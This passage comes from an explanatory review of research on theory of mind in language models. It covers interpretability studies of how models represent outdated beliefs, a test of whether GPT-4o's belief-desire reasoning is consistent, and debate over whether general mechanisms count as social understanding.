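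Much the same heads detected outdated photographs and copied Python lists. Their effects in the belief task correlated at 0.76 with their effects in the photograph task and at 0.90 with those in the Python task. The signals were partly interchangeable. When the model answered questions about beliefs, adding the "outdated" signal from photographs shifted its answers slightly more than adding the signal from belief stories did. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on questions about photographs and 36% of the Python signal's effect on questions about code.

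This is strong evidence that the model uses general mechanisms for these stories, but Sahin and colleagues point out that it may also have belief-specific ones. Their stories involve one person, one change and two possible answers. If Alice and Bob held different outdated beliefs, a signal for "outdated" would not be enough, because the model would also have to identify whose belief the question was about.

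Other research suggests that the general machinery covers more than outdated information. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave models sentences in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in a hypothetical situation or in someone's belief. They found a small part of the models' activations that controls which color the model reports. The part they located using one kind of sentence also controlled the reported color for the other kinds. On a scale where 0 is no better than a random choice and 1 is as good as for the original kind, the average score was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three models.

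These models had only about three billion parameters, and the sentences stated each belief outright. In a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that models of this size couldn't reliably infer a belief from what a character had seen, although models with seven billion parameters could. The first result therefore shows that small models use one mechanism to keep different versions of a fact separate, which is only part of working out what someone believes.

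*Mechanist* (2026) reports that "belief heads" form in the Pythia family of models during training, as the models learn to handle beliefs. This does not necessarily contradict the general account, because a head can be important for beliefs without being used only for them. The two findings would conflict only if those heads turned out to play no part in questions about photographs and similar cases.

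### Resources shared with conversation

In *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026), Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues looked for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. They first compared 48 models' scores on multiple-choice tests of both. The correlation was 0.68, so scores on one account for a little under half of the variation in the other. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, but both abilities could still depend on some other general ability.

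The researchers then borrowed a method from brain imaging. In 20 models, they looked for units whose activity differed between stories that require theory of mind and control stories, some of which were about outdated photographs or timetables. They set these units, at most 1% of the total, to zero. Accuracy in both theory of mind and pragmatics fell more than when they zeroed the same number of unresponsive units.

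Switching off these units hurt entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is where, about as much as it hurt the two social abilities. So the result may be compatible with Sahin and colleagues' findings, even though the units responded differently to beliefs and photographs. The units may respond more to stories about beliefs while contributing to many kinds of tasks.

The evidence for a specifically social resource is weaker. Tsvilodub and colleagues couldn't show that pragmatics suffered more than general language ability. They tried eight ways of selecting the units, and only three did more harm than the control. The selection based on irony and deception, which should be closest to pragmatics, was not one of the three. They call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

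### Whether GPT-4o has a consistent theory

Even a detailed map of the heads wouldn't show whether a model has a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions. Muchovej and colleagues at Yale looked for such a theory in GPT-4o's answers. A model with a theory should give compatible answers when it predicts actions from mental states and when it infers mental states from actions. The theory can differ from the human one. A model would be consistent, though wrong about people, if it predicted that they seek out food they dislike and inferred that anyone who crossed a room for apples dislikes apples.

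In the first set of prompts, a man stands in the corner of a room, with a closed box beside him and a covered basket fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the real contents, what he believes they are and which fruits he likes, and GPT-4o predicts where he will take fruit from. In about 15% of the 243 combinations, he believes that only the basket has something he likes, so a sensible person in his place would walk to it.

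The second set takes place at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Every prompt about fruit has an exact counterpart about films.

GPT-4o's predictions fitted a rule based on beliefs, desires and effort better than any simpler rule in both settings, though less well with films. But its answers to matching prompts often differed. The table shows how closely its answers in one setting predicted those in the other:

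| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two settings |
|---|---|
| The action | 0.48 |
| The beliefs | 0.78 |
| The desires | 0.18 |
| The beliefs and desires together | 0.39 |

The researchers also compared GPT-4o's predictions with its inferences within each setting. For this they used Bayes' rule:

P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

Suppose the man believes that the box has only oranges and the basket only apples, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that GPT-4o gives this walk a probability of 0.9 if he likes only apples, 0.1 if he likes only oranges and 0.2 if he likes both. If the three tastes are equally likely to begin with, GPT-4o should give a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2), or 0.75, that he likes only apples. If its answer is instead that he probably likes both, it isn't using the same theory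 to infer tastes from actions as it uses to predict actions from tastes.

GPT-4o's inferences mostly did not follow from its predictions. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the project, gives the correlations for films as 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. None of the correlations for fruit was positive.

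The prompts stated the real contents of the containers, and GPT-4o may have tended to report these as the man's beliefs. That would explain why its answers about his beliefs agreed across the two settings but had little to do with its predictions.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, but their own more lenient test suggests otherwise. They took the mental state GPT-4o had inferred from an action and checked whether GPT-4o would predict the same action from that mental state. With films, it did 81 to 89% of the time. The two actions appeared equally often, so mental states chosen at random would pass about half the time.

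The researchers expected a consistent model to score close to 100%, but that expectation may be too high. If the man believes the box beside him has both fruits, no preference between them explains why he would walk to the basket. If all such cases counted, a perfectly consistent reasoner that followed the sensible rule would pass only 72% of the time on desires. GPT-4o could score higher than this with films because its predictions departed from the rule.

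GPT-4o's predictions and inferences therefore seem loosely connected, but not based on one stable theory. The version tested dates from May 2024 and answered in a fixed format without thinking first. Muchovej and colleagues expected other models to do similarly, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on a model from 2026. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect better results. It reports that for the most capable models, a single inferred belief was enough to reconstruct a model's responses to 16 different prompts about the same case. But that study concerned the models' own beliefs, and a model could be consistent about those without having a consistent theory of other people.

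### Whether a general mechanism counts

One position is that a mechanism that treats Alice's belief like an old photograph isn't theory of mind. Understanding Alice as a person should include connecting her belief with what she wants and will do, such as driving to Elm Avenue to buy tacos. This is a good objection to treating success on the Sally-Anne story as proof of theory of mind. It is weaker as an argument that models have no theory of mind, because a model could use general machinery to keep track of beliefs and still know a great deal about how people act on them.

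The human case may be similar. According to *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, some psychologists think people have an innate system dedicated to beliefs. Others think children come to understand false beliefs as they develop general abilities, such as working memory and the ability to hold back an obvious answer.

Brain imaging gives some support to both sides. In *Taking common ground into account*, several regions were more active during stories about false beliefs than during stories about false photographs. One was the region above and behind the right ear that responded to attempted harm in the poisoned coffee story. But *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* describes research linking this region and its counterpart on the left to non-mental perspectives as well. The comparison with language models is also indirect, because brain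 scans show which regions are more active, whereas Sahin and colleagues changed the output of individual heads and observed the effect on the answer.

If people also use general machinery to represent beliefs, finding it in a model doesn't show that the model lacks theory of mind. It then matters more whether the model combines beliefs with desires consistently, which the Yale group tested.

A third position is that for many purposes only reliable behavior matters. Someone who uses a model to answer an upset customer needs it to understand the customer correctly, by whatever means. Hu and colleagues partly agree. If a product could harm its users, they recommend testing it in situations as complex as those it will be used in, even if some failures have nothing to do with theory of mind. But a scientist who wants to know whether a model has theory of mind should keep such complications out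 of the tests.

But nobody can test every situation in advance. Muchovej and colleagues argue that a consistent theory would give us more reason to trust a model's judgments in situations unlike those in its training data. So even people who care only about behavior have a reason to care how a model produces it.

### What free answers can test

Free answers can show which explanations a model comes up with by itself, and researchers could use them to run a version of the Yale test in ordinary language. The model would predict what a person will do and say why in one chat, and read what the person did and explain it in another. If the two explanations relied on incompatible ideas about how people behave, that would be evidence against the model having a single theory. Agreement between them would be evidence for one, though the model might instead have learned both answers as familiar routines.

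A free-form answer can't show how the model produced it, even when it includes an explanation. Steele and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. They found that changing one part of Qwen2.5-3B's activations always changed the color it reported but never the person it said should get the object. Changing another part always changed the person, but changed the reported color only 32% of the time. The two effects were less clearly separated in a second model.

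This experiment involved an object's color, not a belief, so it shows only that what a model reports can differ from what it reasons with. If the same is true of beliefs, a model could correctly say where Sally thinks her marble is while basing a prediction on something else. That could explain the gap in SimpleToM between stating beliefs and applying them.

Free answers also can't show whether a model has machinery specifically for reasoning about minds, because it will write "Alice thinks" or "the photograph shows" depending on the question, whatever happens inside it. Answering this requires internal comparisons like the one with photographs, and those depend on what researchers count as theory of mind.

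So far, the internal studies explain only very short answers. In the lookback and photograph experiments, the model answers with a location, a drink or a similar word. Tsvilodub and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and even the probes for motives recorded activations just before a rating. These studies do not explain how a model writes that a girl praised a disappointing present to spare her parents' feelings. A useful next experiment would change the "outdated" signal while a model answers a false-belief question and explains its answer. If the answer changed but the explanation still described the original belief, the explanation could not be a reliable guide to how the model reached its answer.
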